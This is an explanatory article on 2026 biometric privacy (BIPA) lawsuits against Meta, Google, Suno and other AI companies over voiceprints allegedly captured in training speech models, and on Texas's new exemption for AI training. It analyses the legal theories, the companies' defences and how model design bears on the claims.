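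ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows 12 federal cases as of May 28, four of them about meeting software. Ten are in the federal court for northern Illinois, where Judges Steven Seeger and Sunil Harjani are handling six in total. Their rulings could strongly influence whether courts accept the plaintiffs' legal theory.

### From public audio to an alleged voiceprint

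Seven of the Illinois plaintiffs are suing Meta. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) sets out their theory in three steps:

1. **Collection.** Meta allegedly gathered hundreds of thousands of hours of speech by millions of people from websites, research datasets, outside suppliers and its own users' uploads. Voicebox, a speech generator it announced in 2023, trained on more than 50,000 hours of English.
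2. **Extraction.** Software compressed each recording into "acoustic tokens", a sequence of codes that preserves the sound of the speaker's voice. Meta hid parts of the sequence and trained a neural network to fill the gaps. Given two seconds of someone's voice, Voicebox can now continue in that voice. The plaintiffs argue that it could not do so unless it had learned to represent what makes a speaker distinctive.
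3. **No notice or release.** Meta allegedly never told the plaintiffs that it was taking their voiceprints, why, or for how long, and never got their signatures. They argue that later changes to Meta's terms of service came too late and do not bind people without accounts.

The plaintiffs do not know whether Meta used their recordings, but infer that it did from the kind of audio speech models need. Philip Rogers, a Chicago broadcast reporter for four decades, has thousands of hours of clean, single-speaker audio in public archives under his name. That makes him a likely source, but the same is true of nearly every professional broadcaster. The plaintiffs reply that only Meta knows which recordings it used.

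They also point out that Meta paid celebrities such as Judi Dench and John Cena to license their voices, and that it did not offer Illinois and Texas users a feature that translates videos in the speaker's own voice. This suggests that Meta takes biometric law seriously when a product copies a known person, but it is weaker evidence that Meta thought training creates voiceprints.

It is not clear that training extracts a voiceprint from each speaker. Voicebox's ability to copy a new voice shows that it has learned how voices differ, but doesn't show that it has kept a record of each person it was trained on. Jia and Zhang's 2018 system could also speak in the voices of people who were not in its training data. Acoustic tokens are probably not voiceprints either, because they work much like any compressed audio file. An MP3 also preserves the sound of a voice, and if that were enough to make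 a file a voiceprint, BIPA would cover ordinary podcast files.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about how companies prepare the audio. When engineers turn a podcast into training data, they usually need to separate the host's speech from the guests', a step called diarization that often involves computing voice embeddings. Those embeddings are much closer to a voiceprint than anything in the finished model. BIPA regulates collection, so deleting them afterwards might not help the company. Evidence about data preparation could therefore matter more than an inspection of the model.

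The plaintiffs suing Meta claim a separate award under each of five BIPA subsections, which would total $5,000 per person for negligence or $25,000 for recklessness. They also want Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the unlawfully obtained data, because they say the voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" and Meta cannot delete them individually.

### Why plaintiffs prefer biometric law to copyright

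AI companies usually defend training on copyrighted works as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission but is a defense only to copyright infringement. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports that Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, considers BIPA claims novel in this setting and thinks they could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defense. A court could find that a company's copying was fair and still hold that it needed a release to measure the singer's voice.

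Even without the fair use defense, copyright would be a poor basis for many journalists and narrators to sue on, because a broadcaster or publisher often owns their recordings. Copyright also does not protect the sound of a voice, as the actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* found. BIPA gives the claim to the person who spoke and sets a fixed award, so a narrator does not have to prove how much one voice among millions contributed to a model. The musicians are suing under both copyright law and BIPA, while the claims against Meta all rest on Illinois law.

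In its motion to dismiss the musicians' suit over Lyria, Google (2026) argues that the Copyright Act displaces their BIPA claim. The musicians uploaded their songs to YouTube under a broad license, and Google says BIPA would let them revoke it.

That argument works better against musicians who own their recordings than against reporters who don't. BIPA also prohibits something other than copying, since a company that lawfully owns a recording can still need the speaker's consent to make a voiceprint from it. But David Greene's suit over Google's podcast voice gives the plaintiffs little help, because his claims concern how the output sounds rather than the training recordings at issue in their case.

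### The companies' defenses

Google mainly argues against the BIPA claims that training audio is not a voiceprint. It says the musicians' theory rests on one speculative paragraph of their complaint, alleging that Google "could not have built" Lyria's singing voices without extracting representations of real ones. Google also says that, by the musicians' own account, it anonymized the recordings, chopped them up and mixed them together.

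Google also notes that anyone can download and inspect Magenta RealTime, an 800-million-parameter model related to Lyria, and that the plaintiffs have not identified a single voiceprint or recognizable speaker in it. This is good evidence that the theory is hard to prove from a finished model, but it doesn't show what Google's software computed during training. Lyria may also differ from Magenta RealTime.

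A privacy notice for ProducerAI, a Google music service, complicates the company's defense. In it, Google tells users that "the models may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording." Google replies that the notice covers only what users upload to that service, and that the musicians' songs came from elsewhere. That is a fair answer to the claim that the notice proves the musicians' case, but the notice still shows that a music generator can handle voiceprints and that Google knows how to warn people about them.

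The companies also argue that the data could not identify anyone. Under the capability test, the data must make it possible to identify Rogers, but it does not matter that nobody tried. Google relies on *Zellmer*, in which Facebook's face signatures failed that requirement. The journalists have an advantage because their recordings are in public archives under their names, so Meta may have had both their voices and their names. Meta would still have needed to keep the two together and have a way of matching them.

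The plaintiffs get little from BIPA's other category, "biometric information", because training a speech generator does not use the data to identify anyone.

#### Work done outside Illinois

In January 2026, Suno (2026) moved to dismiss the musicians' Illinois case for lack of jurisdiction over the company, or else to transfer it. Udio made a similar request in April. Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* summarizes Udio's argument that running a website people can open anywhere does not let an Illinois court hear claims about how Udio developed its technology.

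If the company won that point, the musicians could still sue where it is based. A court there would still have to decide whether BIPA applies to training that took place outside Illinois. The plaintiffs suing Meta argue that they spoke and recorded in Illinois, that public archives label their work as coming from Chicago, and that Meta sells the resulting products in the state. The sales are Meta's clearest link to Illinois, but they come after the alleged collection. If engineers downloaded the files and trained the models elsewhere, a court could find that the conduct BIPA regulates happened outside the state.

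#### What judges have said

By early August 2026, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the May suits too, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The e-commerce news site Shopifreaks (2026) reports that both companies argue in their motions that the plaintiffs have alleged no facts showing that anyone used their voices.

Illinois federal judges have dismissed BIPA complaints for this kind of gap. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), Judge Harjani held that software can compute a code from an uploaded photo, which it uses to recognize copies, without necessarily scanning the faces in the photo. Harjani is also hearing the musicians' case against Google, where Google similarly argues that software can learn from a song without measuring the singer. In April 2026 another judge dismissed a suit over photos taken at Northwestern University events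 because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the photo-sharing software collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026).

By contrast, Mealey's reports that an August ruling let a claim over biometric voice data proceed against the meeting assistant Otter.ai. But those plaintiffs knew that Otter had recorded their meetings, while people who suspect that a company trained a model on their voices have to guess whether it did.

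Musicians have had more success against Suno by focusing on what its software produces. The Tokyo Ticker's *Your voice is not a genre* (2026) reported in November that a federal judge in Massachusetts let their proposed class action continue. The musicians allege that a user can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. Their complaint also cites BIPA, but the case centers on publicity rights.

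### Two ways to build a voice model

Whether a finished model contains voiceprints depends on its design. Suppose that two companies each train a speech generator on the same 10,000 narrators.

The first company's model includes a table with one embedding for each narrator. To produce speech in a narrator's voice, the software looks up that narrator's entry, such as number 412. Replacing the name with a number does not permanently anonymize the entry, because the company could have the model read a sentence as number 412, compute an ordinary voice embedding from the result and compare it with recordings of known people. If the speech sounds enough like the narrator, the entry can identify a person, as the capability test requires.

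The second company's model has only general weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. Each narrator's recordings changed these numbers slightly, but no group of them is specific to narrator 412. A model can be large enough to hold hidden copies of speakers' embeddings. At 256 numbers each, embeddings for a million speakers would take 256 million numbers, well below Magenta RealTime's 800 million parameters. But memorizing each speaker would do little to improve a model that learns by filling gaps, since the surrounding audio already reveals how the speaker sounds.

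A model is more likely to memorize the voice of someone like Rogers, who has thousands of hours of recordings online. A practical test would be to supply no audio and either ask the model for his voice by name or give it the opening words of a well-known broadcast. If listeners or matching software recognized the result as Rogers, the weights would contain something that identifies him. If the model needed a sample of his voice, the sample could explain the resemblance.

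The table applies BIPA to both designs. The answers are inferences, and they assume that a court adopts the capability test.

| Stage | An embedding for each speaker | General weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading public recordings | Probably no voiceprint yet | Probably no voiceprint yet |
| Preparing the audio and training | Probably a voiceprint, if the company can link it to a person | Possibly a voiceprint, if the software computes embeddings along the way |
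| Keeping the finished model | Probably a voiceprint | Probably not, unless the model can reproduce a particular person's voice without a sample |
| Removing one person | Delete the recordings and the entry, though the person's influence on the other weights remains | Retrain the model without the recordings |

Many commercial services combine the two designs. A cloning company can train general weights on a large collection of speech and then save a profile of each voice that a customer uploads. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) accuses ElevenLabs of building an $11 billion business on voice-cloning products. A saved profile would be much easier to classify as a voiceprint than the weights, but it would describe the uploaded voice, not the voices of the narrators in the training data.

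Treating general weights as voiceprints would also have odd results. Meta has released parts of some of its speech models for others to use. If the weights contained the voiceprints of everyone in the training data, anyone who downloaded them would possess biometric data from a vast number of strangers. Even a hobbyist could then have to publish a retention schedule for that data, although nobody knows the strangers' names.

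### Texas's exemption for AI training

Texas's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's biometric consent statute to address AI training directly.

Under one change to the statute, a company cannot treat someone as having consented "based solely on the existence of an image or other media" online, unless that person made it public. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as exempting biometric identifiers that people make public themselves, which the statute implies but does not state outright. Under that reading, a podcaster who uploads her own show loses protection, but a guest on the show keeps it, as does a reporter whose station posted the broadcast.

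Another change makes this distinction mostly irrelevant to AI training, however. The biometric statute no longer applies to training, processing or storing voiceprints to develop or offer AI models, unless someone uses a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". So a Texas company could probably train a speech generator on the guest's voice without asking. Selling the generator seems to be exempt too, even if it can clone voices, because imitating a person is different from identifying one.

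The company would lose the exemption if it used the system to name the speakers in a recording. If a company captures a voiceprint for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose that the statute does not exempt, a separate clause applies the rules on possession and destruction, along with the penalties. That clause does not mention the duty to get consent, which would be hard to meet after the voiceprint had been captured.

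A further exception covers AI that prevents or investigates fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity, and it does not exclude AI that identifies people. A company could train a model on public voices, use it to recognize suspected fraudsters on the phone and argue that the biometric statute never applied. Voice matching for security is a large part of the market, so this exception could cover many of the systems that identify people.

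Texas regulates training much as European law regulates voice analysis, according to how a company uses the data. Developers therefore don't have to find millions of speakers. But a collection of voiceprints also remains largely unregulated until someone misuses it, and outsiders may not notice the misuse.

The speakers cannot sue in Texas, but after a consumer complains through the state's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the type of data that a company used to train its system. Under the new act, a violation of the biometric statute can also bring a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 if a court finds that the company cannot cure it. Marin, Rogers and the other Illinois plaintiffs can sue Meta themselves, but they cannot demand such a description and may have to survive a motion to dismiss before they learn whether their voices were in the training data.
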